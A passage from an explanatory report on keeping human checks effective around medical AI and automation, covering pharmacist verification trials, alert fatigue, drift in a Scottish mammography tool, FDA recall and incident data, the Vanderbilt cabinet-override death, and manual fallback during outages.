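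A person who decides before seeing the machine's answer still finds whatever they would have found alone, but loses some of the machine's help if they then ignore it. A department could reduce that loss by sending cases where the two disagree to a colleague, who has no earlier decision to defend. This works best when the software seldom raises false alarms, because otherwise the colleague has to check a large part of the work.

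### Showing how sure the machine is

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch recommends showing the probability of each output, explaining how the system reasons and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. In the Michigan trial, pharmacists who saw the model's uncertainty were between a quarter of a second and two seconds faster per vial than those who saw only its advice. They also rejected more vials, both incorrectly and correctly filled.

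The extra caution also led pharmacists to reject more correct vials. When the model approved a correct vial, pharmacists who saw its uncertainty rejected it 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for the others. Lester and colleagues cite an average of about 1,215 prescriptions a week at an American community pharmacy, so at those rates the chart would cause about 60 more unnecessary second looks a week. These seem worthwhile if the chart helps pharmacists catch more wrong drugs. There is some evidence that it does, since pharmacists who saw it caught 96.1 percent of wrong drugs and the others caught 91.8 percent.

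Showing people the model's confidence score can't help when a wrong answer has a high score. Explaining the model's answers doesn't reliably make people more careful either. Lester and colleagues mention work by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations may have led people to rely too much on the AI.

### Fewer and firmer alerts

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because most of them turn out not to matter. PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, cites override rates as high as 96 percent for alerts in medical software. A doctor quoted by EyeWorld sees some alerts five to ten times a day and usually clicks them away at once. If 96 warnings in 100 really are irrelevant, someone who dismisses them all unread is right 96 times, so the habit seems harmless until a relevant one appears. Citigroup's trader similarly overrode a list of 711 warnings without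 scrolling down.

Hospitals often create this problem by switching on every alert the software offers. A PSNet commentary advises starting with a few types, because it is hard to decide which to remove once staff are receiving too many. It also suggests giving doctors ready-written orders, which prevent some errors instead of warning about them. Another study, summarised on PSNet, used software to find antibiotic overdoses in past prescriptions. The researchers concluded that such records can help a hospital make its alerts more relevant.

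For the most dangerous doses, a hospital can replace the warning with a hard block. PSQH's *ISMP: Small Effort, Big Payoff* describes an overdose of amphotericin B, a drug for serious fungal infections. The drug comes in a conventional form and a fatty form, which is given at higher doses. A message to verify that the dose was no more than 1.5 mg per kilogram appeared on the doctor's screen, but it vanished when the doctor pressed Enter. The pharmacist then wrongly thought the order was for the fatty form, and the nurse also missed the error.

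A general rule that blocked any order above ten times the normal dose would have stopped Garcia's order, which was 38 times too large, and would rarely stop a correct one. It would probably not have stopped the amphotericin error, because normal doses of the fatty form are only about three times the conventional limit. Drugs like that need their own limits, which take pharmacists time to set. Some patients need unusual doses, so a second pharmacist should be able to lift a block after calling the doctor.

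Better screens would also reduce the number of errors that trigger alerts. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter said that Boeing's engineers watched pilots test a cockpit for thousands of hours. Watching doctors change an order from 193 mg to 160 mg for a few afternoons might have exposed the problem with the unit setting at UCSF.

Hard blocks look like the best of the four designs to start with. They don't need a tired person to notice the error, although they work only for errors that someone has anticipated.

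### A second person who starts from the patient

Patient Safety Solutions, a consulting firm, passes on a recommendation that hospitals consider an independent double-check when a nurse takes a high-risk drug from a cabinet on override. At UCSF, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all handled the order, but their checks were not independent. Chan, the pharmacist, saw the number he had asked for, and Levitt, the nurse, saw a dose that two colleagues had apparently agreed on. If another nurse had been asked whether the package matched the screen, that nurse would also have said yes.

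A second check is much more useful when the checker starts from the patient's details. Anyone who calculated the dose from Garcia's weight, at the usual 5 mg per kilogram, before looking at the order would have got about 193 mg and then seen 6,160 mg on the screen. Likewise, a second radiologist should read the scan before seeing the first one's report or the AI's marks.

This takes skilled staff time, so hospitals can't do it for everything. It makes most sense for drugs that can kill with a single wrong dose, children's doses that depend on weight, and disagreements between a person and a machine.

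### When a human check adds nothing

The Michigan figures also support an argument for taking the person out. Lester and colleagues cite estimates that pharmacists spend 30 to 48 percent of their time verifying medicines. Suppose that 100 vials contain the wrong drug and that the model wrongly approves 1.5 percent of them, in line with its normal accuracy. The trial's results then give these estimates:

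| Who decides | Wrong vials that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 19 |
| Pharmacist with advice only | 8 |
| Pharmacist with advice and uncertainty | 4 |
| Model alone | 1 or 2 |

The model's advice makes pharmacists much better at the task, but the model alone does even better, because pharmacists sometimes overrule it when it has correctly rejected a vial. A pharmacy might therefore let the model release every vial it approves and have pharmacists examine only those it rejects. Pharmacists would then check far fewer vials and have more time to talk to patients and question doubtful prescriptions.

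The 1.5 percent figure is the weak point. The model learned to recognise 352 products from photographs taken by one mail-order pharmacy's robot, and internal results like this often get worse at a new site. The figure also covers mostly correct vials, whereas wrong vials in real pharmacies will often contain look-alike tablets, on which the model makes most of its errors. The model only compares tablets with a prescription, so it would approve an overdose if the vial held the right product.

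A safer arrangement would keep the pharmacist and release a vial only if it passed both the pharmacist's check and the model's. A colleague would decide when the two disagreed. In the example, at the trial's rates, fewer than one in 100 wrong vials would pass both checks, though the colleague could also let some through by mistake. The checks would also disagree on many correct vials, so a pharmacy would have to decide whether it can spare the staff to review them.

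UCSF made a similar decision when it stopped having pharmacists check the packing robot. Dropping the check was reasonable as far as counting went, since a robot counts better than a person and a pharmacist comparing 38½ tablets with an order for 38½ would have found no mistake. One reader of Carr's blog argued that a monitored machine is safer than a person who counts pills all day with hardly any oversight. Carr replied that nobody was proposing to unplug the machines, and that the issue was how to divide the work between them and people.

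Carr also thinks that a pharmacist or technician packing the tablets by hand would almost certainly have noticed the error. That is probably too confident, as Chan had just approved the dose on a screen and Levitt went on to give it. But Levitt did hesitate at the pile of tablets, while Chan had not hesitated at the number on the screen. Packing by hand had also served as a check that nobody had written down, because it put the dose in front of someone who knew what a normal one looked like.

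Before dropping a human check, a hospital can review the past year's records and list every error the check caught, including those it was never meant to catch. The hospital can then look for a cheaper way to catch each kind. For the packing robot, a rule could have sent any single dose of more than ten tablets to a pharmacist before it left the building.

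## Detecting failures after installation

People who check a machine's output see one case at a time, so they may not notice that the machine has become less accurate. A radiologist who dismisses twelve false alarms in a morning instead of the usual four may think the morning was unusual. To detect the change, somebody has to count results over weeks and compare them with the site's normal results.

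A model that passed its tests can still perform differently after installation, which engineers call drift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example when a screening programme starts inviting younger women. In concept drift, the same signs come to mean something different, for example when a new treatment leaves scars that look like tumours. A change in equipment can also cause drift, even if the patients stay the same.

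### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in Scotland ran a commercial mammography tool, Mia, on old scans of 55,916 women from a regional screening programme. Radiologists had recalled 5 percent of these women for further tests. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7 percent. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the scans well, but the threshold was far too low for this site. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on this model of X-ray machine.

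The manufacturer used part of the data to set a new threshold for the site. The researchers then found that Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each of four X-ray machines, and that the dates matched an upgrade to the machines' software. Before the upgrade, Mia would have recalled between 8.3 and 13.2 percent of women each month, and afterwards between 23.8 and 38.6 percent. Mia had not changed, and the radiologists who did the first reading of the scans recalled about as many women as before.

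The staggered dates make it unlikely that a change in the women attending caused the jump. The upgrade included several enhancements that could have altered the images, but the study does not show which feature of the images was responsible. With separate thresholds for the old and new software, Mia would have recalled 13.0 percent of women and caught 91.4 percent of the cancers found at screening. The first radiologist recalled 5.4 percent of women and caught 86.1 percent of those cancers.

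No woman was affected, because the researchers used old scans. In live use, radiologists would probably have complained within days about the extra flags. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the tool would flag fewer women and nobody would have a reason to complain.

The researchers traced the problem through the image files, whose headers record the software version. A hospital could have a program read that field and send an alert when a new version first appears. The hospital would also need to make somebody responsible for reading the alert, as Knight's 97 unread emails showed.

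### Counting flags every week

Suppose a site examines 1,000 women a week and its tool normally recommends recalling 4 percent of them. The weekly figure will vary by chance, and the standard error gives the typical size of that variation:

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) = about 0.62 percentage points

Three standard errors above normal is 4 + 1.86, or about 5.9 percent, so a week with 59 or more flags instead of the usual 40 is a warning. Chance alone would produce such a week about once in eight years. A week below about 2.1 percent also needs investigating.

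The site should keep a separate count for each X-ray machine. Suppose the 1,000 examinations come equally from five machines, and an upgrade raises the rate on one of them from 4 to 12 percent. The overall rate rises to only 5.6 percent, which is under the limit. The limit for that machine's 200 weekly examinations is 8.2 percent, so a separate count should reveal the change within a week or two.

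A fall in the number of cancers found takes much longer to show. Suppose screening normally finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and drift reduces this to 4.5. The standard error of a weekly count of 6 is √6, or about 2.4, so even a week with no cancers would be within three standard errors of normal. Over several weeks, the average shortfall grows faster than the chance variation:

- Shortfall after *n* weeks: 1.5 × *n*
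- Three standard errors after *n* weeks: 3 × √(6 × *n*)

The two are equal after 24 weeks, by which time the site has missed 36 cancers it would normally have found. A unit that examines 5,000 women a year would need nearly five years to reach the same point. With a limit of two standard errors, the larger site would wait only about 11 weeks, but it would have to investigate many more false warnings.

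A tool can fail while its flag rate stays stable, by flagging the same number of women but the wrong ones. Sites therefore need several measures. The times below are rough estimates for the site with 1,000 examinations a week.

| What to track | What it can reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Flags and rejected images on each machine | A change in the images or the patients | Days to weeks |
| Scores on a fixed set of old scans | A change in the AI software | The same day |
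| Share of flags that lead to a diagnosis | Flags becoming less reliable | Months |
| Cancers found at screening | A large fall in sensitivity | About six months |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | Cancers that both the tool and the radiologists missed | A year or more |

The fixed set is useful because manufacturers often update the AI itself. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes an update that gave the highest score to more of the cancers found at screening but made no difference to interval cancers. However, a fixed set would not have revealed the Scottish problem, because neither the AI nor the old scans would have changed, so the scores would have stayed the same. After an equipment change, the site has to look at new scans.

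Correcting drift is harder than finding it. The manufacturer needed 16,204 examinations, including 200 confirmed cancers, to set Mia's thresholds, and then 35 more cancers from examinations after the upgrade. The Scottish researchers doubted that many screening centres could collect enough data or adjust a threshold by themselves, and suggested a national scheme. Until new thresholds are ready, a small hospital may have to stop using the tool on the affected machine.

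### Product recalls

A hospital may also learn of a fault from the manufacturer or a regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of recalls, in which a company withdraws or corrects a device, sometimes with a software fix. Many faults will first appear in ordinary use, because most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a trial on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

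*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to the recall list and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). Manufacturers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4 percent) came within a year of authorisation, about double the share reported for all 510(k) devices. Recalls of AI devices therefore came earlier, but were not necessarily twice as common. Early recalls suggest that the faults were present at launch, because drift would usually take longer to appear.

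The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Alternatively, their devices may be more widely used, so more people could find the faults. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use.

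Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, considers the lack of required clinical studies one of the main causes of the recalls, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. He proposed that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the manufacturer has published no clinical evidence. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support for the link with clinical evidence. The researchers followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them, half of those within 458 days. For each feature of a device, the researchers estimated a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of recall at any given time with and without the feature.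 A ratio of 2 means twice the risk, and 1 means no difference.

With more than 30 features and only 43 recalls, some features would look important by chance. Ren and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian model, which let them assume that most features matter little unless the data strongly show otherwise. Under this model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies within the interval shown.

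| Feature of the device | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combines software with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| Safety notice in Europe, no adverse event report in the US | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
| Reported problem with how people used it | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Reports with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
| Both a European notice and a US report | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84–5.20 |
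| No information on whether a clinical study exists | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

Only the first two intervals exclude 1, but Ren and colleagues describe all seven features as raising the risk because they required only an 80 percent probability that a ratio was above 1. The second result is also less useful for prediction than it looks, because manufacturers issue European safety notices to announce corrective action, and a notice and a recall may therefore record the same repair.

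Before adjustment, companies had recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of devices with one. The difference is smaller in the model. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year is 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and both estimates are very uncertain. Devices without clinical studies probably have more recalls, but neither paper shows that running a study would have prevented them. Companies that pay for studies may also be more careful in other ways.

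The clearest result is that companies recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of software-only devices, which include many tools for reading scans. Hardware adds parts that can fail, and a recall for a faulty cable is not evidence about the AI. The low figure for software is only partly reassuring, because companies may fix faults in ordinary updates that never appear on the recall list. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices had received software updates.

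### Injuries reported with AI devices

The FDA also collects reports of individual incidents in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five working days for some high-risk events. Manufacturers send more than 95 percent of the reports, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

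Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined these reports along with court records. Its main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In about three years on the market without AI, TruDi had drawn seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the company Acclarent announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

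The later reports describe at least 10 injured people. Most allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. The fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after alleged damage to a major artery, and both have sued. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology.

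Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" linking TruDi or its AI to any injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four years, roughly a ninefold increase in reports per year. But nobody has published how many operations used TruDi in each period. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems, and sinus surgery can injure an artery even without a navigation system.

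It is also unclear whether the AI could have caused the reported errors. The company says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plans a path between two points. Most of the reports concern the displayed position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The displayed position could have been wrong because of the AI, the tracking equipment or the way staff set up the system. Investigators would need the system's logs from each operation, and a comparison with operations in which surgeons used TruDi without the AI features, to find out.

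In two other cases that Reuters describes, the reports mention no injuries:

- Sonio Detect helps doctors examine ultrasound images of a fetus. One report alleged that its algorithm labelled parts of the fetus wrongly. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue.
- At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the incidents and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with the display of data, and had told the FDA that confused users caused some incidents.

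Medtronic's answer may be right, but outsiders cannot check it because the company declined to explain every incident fully. A display fault can delay treatment as much as a wrong classification can. Whether staff can still rely on the monitor matters more to a hospital than whether the learned model or the surrounding software caused the failure.

Reuters counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only 115, about 8 percent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The FDA warns that its reports often lack detail, may describe the same incident twice and are not enough on their own to establish blame.

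### Why the database says little about imaging AI

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of the reports, mainly a blood glucose monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes. The makers of these two products may have been more diligent about reporting, so the high counts do not show that the products were especially bad. But very few of the reports were about the hundreds of tools that read scans.

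The reports also omit basic facts. None of the 943 recorded where the event took place, 32 percent gave no date, and 73 percent did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Both reports classified as deaths stated, or strongly suggested, that the device was not involved.

Drift is especially hard to record in such a system. A report describes an event, such as a cracked part or a wrong glucose reading. If a model's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, there may be no single event to report, and nothing in the software is broken. To report a missed cancer, staff would have to learn that the tumour had been visible on an earlier scan, find out that the tool had not flagged it, and decide that this was more than an ordinary miss. All 36 missed cancers in the monitoring example could easily go unreported.

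Lyell, Wang and Coiera (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed reports of 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices, including mammography systems. According to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82 percent involved problems in acquiring the data that the AI needed, and 11 percent involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Patients were harmed in 16 percent of the events. Mistakes in how people used the devices were more common among the harmful events than among the rest, so a hospital that monitors only the model's accuracy will overlook some of the most dangerous problems.

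*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of 429 reports (25 percent). Another 148 (34 percent) had too little information to tell. Because the 108 were only possible cases, the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about 60 percent.

### Late and missing reports

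These weaknesses also affect medical devices without AI. A 2025 study in the *BMJ* covered about 4.4 million reports on devices of all kinds. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers sent 71 percent on time and 9.1 percent more than 180 days after learning of the event, while 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could reduce late reporting considerably by pressing a few companies.

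Manufacturers can also combine many events in one report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a newer *BMJ* study of this practice. The FDA said it had ended the practice in 2019, but the practice continued through unpublished exemptions. In 57 percent of these summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. Eleven percent of the reports wrongly listed only one event, which made the count of events too low by nearly 12,000.

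Many incidents never reach a manufacturer. ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, put AI in diagnosis first on its 2026 list of patient safety concerns, warning that it could lead to missed, delayed and wrong diagnoses. The failure to recognise and report harm came fifth. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) adds that about half of all harm to patients goes unreported, according to a government inspector's data. ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff fear speaking up. Its list ranks concerns rather than measured harm, so it does not show that AI already harms more patients than, for example, staff shortages do.

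As with the Dutch pouch incidents, nobody can calculate an error rate from reports without knowing how often people used the product. A hospital can record the number of scans its tool processes along with every suspected error. For each suspected error, staff should also save the image, the tool's score and the software versions, because nobody can reproduce the result after the next update without them.

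The FDA has lost some of its capacity to investigate these problems itself. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of 40 AI scientists in its main imaging unit were laid off or left in 2025. Their work had included checking whether models performed worse over time.

ECRI may take on part of the task. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced in November 2026 that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He said ECRI had also begun to receive reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. He gave no timetable and named no hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). If hospitals send their flag rates and software versions to a shared system, it could reveal within days that the same upgrade had affected all of them, which voluntary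 reports of single incidents are unlikely to do.

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide who has authority to take a device out of use. A radiologist can ignore one doubtful flag, but somebody else may have to suspend the tool for the whole department and later decide that it is safe to restart. If a weekly count crosses its limit on a Friday evening and the only person who can suspend the tool is away until Monday, the site will keep using the tool all weekend despite having detected the fault.

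## Returning to manual work when a system is down or bypassed

When a tool stops, or somebody suspends it, people have to do its work by hand (manual fallback) or leave it undone. Working by hand takes more than willing staff. If a hospital ward loses its dispensing cabinet and its electronic records at the same time, it needs:

- Information: a list of patients with their allergies, medicines and doses, how often they take each one and when they last took it.
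- Stock: medicines that staff can reach without the cabinet, in known quantities.
- Staff: enough people to do the work and the checks that the software was doing.
- Authority: somebody on duty who can order the switch to manual work without waiting for a repair.
- A way back: a method for getting the handwritten records into the system afterwards.

Staff can be the hardest of these to find at short notice. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. If the software stopped, a screening unit that had reduced its staff to match would have about 1.8 times its usual reading work (1 ÷ 0.56). A hospital ward would need extra staff sooner, because its next round of medicines can't be delayed for a few days as screening can.

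People also fall back on manual work while a system is still running, because it is slow or they can't find what they need in it. Nobody announces such a bypass, so it doesn't bring the extra checks that a declared outage would. A patient died after a bypass of this kind at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in December 2017.

### The death at Vanderbilt

Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed. On 26 December she went for a scan, felt claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order entered the system at 2:47 p.m. and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49, according to records federal inspectors examined the following autumn. After that, the cabinet could have released midazolam normally.

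The nurse who went to fetch it, RaDonda Vaught, was helping out across the unit and training a new colleague. She told the inspectors that Versed was not on Murphey's list. The cabinet showed generic names by default, which probably explains why she missed it. According to court documents cited in KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, she typed "VE" and got no Versed, so she used an override, which unlocked many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. The cabinet then showed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. She took it at 2:59, ten minutes after the right drug had become available.

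Vaught missed several signs of the mistake. The screen displayed a notice in a red box that overrides were for urgent orders. The cabinet also prompted her to enter a reason, but she could not later remember what she had entered, according to NewsChannel 5's *TBI report on nurse killing patient*. Vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid, whereas Versed comes only as a liquid. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* explains that she turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions and never read the name on the front. The cap carried a warning that the drug causes paralysis.

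A barcode scan at the bedside would have shown that the vial did not match the order, but the hospital had not yet installed scanners in radiology. The radiology nurses had declined to give the sedative because Murphey would need monitoring. Vaught gave the injection and left. Murphey lay in a side room, where staff could see her only through a camera that was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. A porter found her unresponsive, and the emergency call went out at 3:29. She died early the next morning.

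Staff had little to gain from the override. They had already injected the tracer for the scan and had to wait about half an hour for it to spread through her body, which was long enough to call the pharmacy. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, says nurses should use an override only when even a short delay would put the patient at risk.

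### Where the fault lay

Vaught testified that overrides were part of daily practice. Vanderbilt had recently replaced its electronic records system, and she said the hospital told nurses to use overrides to get around the resulting delays at the cabinets. She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, according to WABE's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides* reports that her lawyer argued the records system, the cabinets and the pharmacy were not exchanging information in time.

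A former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution supported part of this account, saying that all the nurses were experiencing delays in late 2017. Advisory Board (2022) reports that a nurse educator gave similar testimony, but that the hospital's medication safety officer said the technical faults had been fixed weeks before the death. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

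Both accounts of the delays could be true. Nurses who had used overrides every day for weeks might not have stopped when the fault was repaired, particularly if nobody told them. With 20 overrides in three days for one patient, a red warning box would have become routine. But the delays don't fully explain the error, because the pharmacist approved this order within two minutes.

Prosecutors argued that the override was reckless and stressed the warnings Vaught had ignored. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation and had already lost her nursing licence.

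The opposing view is that the hospital had left too much to one person's attention. A state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", although the department did not discipline the hospital. In *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*, ECRI criticises reliance on the "five rights" of giving medicines (the right patient, drug, dose, route and time), which it regards as broad goals, not procedures. ECRI also asks why the defence did not call an expert to explain how a person can look at warnings without taking them in.

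Vaught had several chances to read the label, and she should not have left the patient unwatched even if the drug had been correct. But the hospital had made it easy to take the wrong drug. A search for two letters could release a paralysing drug, and PSQH notes that the hospital required no specific precautions before a nurse removed one by override. A manager could have found this weakness beforehand by checking how often nurses used overrides, because a ward that overrides its cabinet many times a day without emergencies is partly working without the cabinet's safeguards.

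### Changing the search without slowing an emergency

KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found at least seven incidents, reported between 2019 and April 2022, in which staff typed three or fewer letters and gave a patient the wrong drug, or nearly did. In one, a nurse withdrew ketorolac, a painkiller, instead of ketamine, an anaesthetic whose name first differs at the fourth letter, and the patient needed treatment for bleeding.

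The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) recommends requiring at least five letters for override searches on dispensing cabinets. Its president emeritus, Michael Cohen, told KFF Health News that few cabinets hold two drugs with the same first five letters. Complete drug lists can require more. ISMP's *Call to Action* cites a 2024 study of real lists in which the two most similar names on a list shared between 4 and 29 opening characters, most often 14. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and hydroxyzine, an allergy drug, share seven. ISMP therefore wants searches to require just enough letters to leave one name on the screen.

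Longer searches can delay treatment in emergencies. A nurse near Atlanta typed the first five letters of Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, but got no result because she had left out the hyphen. She tried the generic name and called the pharmacy. After almost 20 minutes, she gave up and took the drug from an unpowered cart that the hospital kept for power cuts. She would prefer hospitals to store dangerous drugs separately and not require longer searches for other drugs.

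Hospitals can reduce this delay by keeping emergency drugs at the top of the screen, as ISMP suggests, and letting staff practise the new search before it goes live. For a paralysing drug, ISMP also recommends asking the nurse to confirm a relevant fact, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator. This looks like a better safeguard than extra letters alone. Murphey was awake and breathing on her own, so the question would have given a nurse who thought she was taking out a mild sedative good reason to stop.

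After the death, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from its override list but kept rocuronium, a faster-acting paralysing drug that doctors need to insert a breathing tube. In November 2018 a hospital pharmacist showed the inspectors that typing "RO" brought up rocuronium and that selecting it opened the drawer. The container had an orange warning sticker. The hospital argued that further restrictions could harm patients by delaying the drug in an emergency. That is a fair point, but answering a question about ventilation takes only a few seconds.

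KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error*, from 2026, reports that the two main manufacturers, Omnicell and BD, have since updated their machines and that many hospitals now require barcode checks wherever a patient receives medicine. In 2022 Omnicell's five-letter search was still off by default, and in 2024 ISMP noted that hospitals had to configure the longer searches themselves. A pharmacy can test its own settings by typing two letters on the override screen.

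### When the records system stops

In a declared outage, everyone knows the system is down, but the paper charts that replace it may be incomplete. King's College Hospital in London moved its critical care prescriptions to paper when its electronic system stopped without warning. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues compared the paper charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy (abstract, *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, 2019).

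| What went wrong | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong frequencies, omissions, duplicates and unintended prescriptions | 11 |
| The offline chart did not show how often to give the drug | 6 |
| A dose's scheduled time had passed and nobody ordered a one-off dose | 5 |
| Staff did not give the medicine | 3 |
| A nurse was unfamiliar with an additional chart | 1 |

That is about one error for every two patients. The abstract gives no figure for a normal day, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. The six missing frequencies are easier to attribute to the fallback, and five of them involved critical medicines. A hospital could find this fault before an outage by printing a chart and asking a nurse whether it contains enough information to give the next dose.

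Pharmacists double-checked 68 percent of the paper charts. They could not check the rest because of the timing of the outage. A plan that relies on pharmacists therefore needs to cover nights and weekends, when fewer of them are working.

Safety reports from other hospitals point to similar weaknesses. In a 2018 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, Larsen and colleagues searched about 80,000 reports from a US hospital group and found 76 related to downtime of the records system. Almost half concerned laboratory orders and results, and about one in seven concerned medicines. In 46 percent of the reports, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or had none to follow. Incident reports can't show how often fallbacks fail, but these suggest that a plan covering only medicines would miss much of the problem.

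Stock levels can be just as hard to establish. Staff can generally open cabinet drawers by hand with keys, but the count on the last report may be wrong. Alzahrani and colleagues found that mismatches between recorded and actual stock were more common for insulin and other multi-dose vials, and for liquids in refrigerators outside the cabinet. A ward may need some of these medicines within the hour, so staff should check the stock itself before relying on a printed count.

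On 19 July 2024, the computer security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide and affected many hospitals at once. Technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, so hospitals needed extra people for the repairs as well as for the manual work. A plan to borrow staff or equipment from a neighbouring hospital would have been less useful than usual, because the neighbour might have the same problem.

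Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later used scans of internet-accessible services to estimate the effect on American hospitals. They reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 759 of 2,232 hospitals had disruptions that day. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as access to records or images. Most services returned within six hours. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed the outages with the hospitals. The study is evidence of how widely one faulty update can spread, but it did not measure harm to patients, and a service that looks unavailable from outside may still work inside the hospital.

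### Why an exchange may stay closed

Shortly after 7 a.m. on 1 October 2020, a memory fault disabled one of two storage devices in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's trading system. The other device should have taken over immediately, but the automatic switch failed because one setting was wrong. The device's manual had described that setting incorrectly. A test that simulated a memory fault would have exposed the problem.

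Engineers forced the switch later that morning, but brokers had already sent in orders. To restart the system, the exchange would have had to discard those orders and ask brokers to resend them, and not all the brokers were ready. The exchange stayed closed all day, for the first time since it became fully electronic in 1999. Afterwards it worked out rules with brokers for reopening after a failure. In November 2024 it also lengthened its trading day by half an hour, partly to allow more time to recover from an outage.

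At CME, the futures exchange, people had to decide whether to switch to the backup site near New York. On the evening of 27 November 2025, the cooling failed at the data centre in Aurora, near Chicago, that houses CME's trading system. According to press reports, CME chose not to switch because the first information it received suggested a short interruption. Trading in most of its markets stopped for about ten hours.

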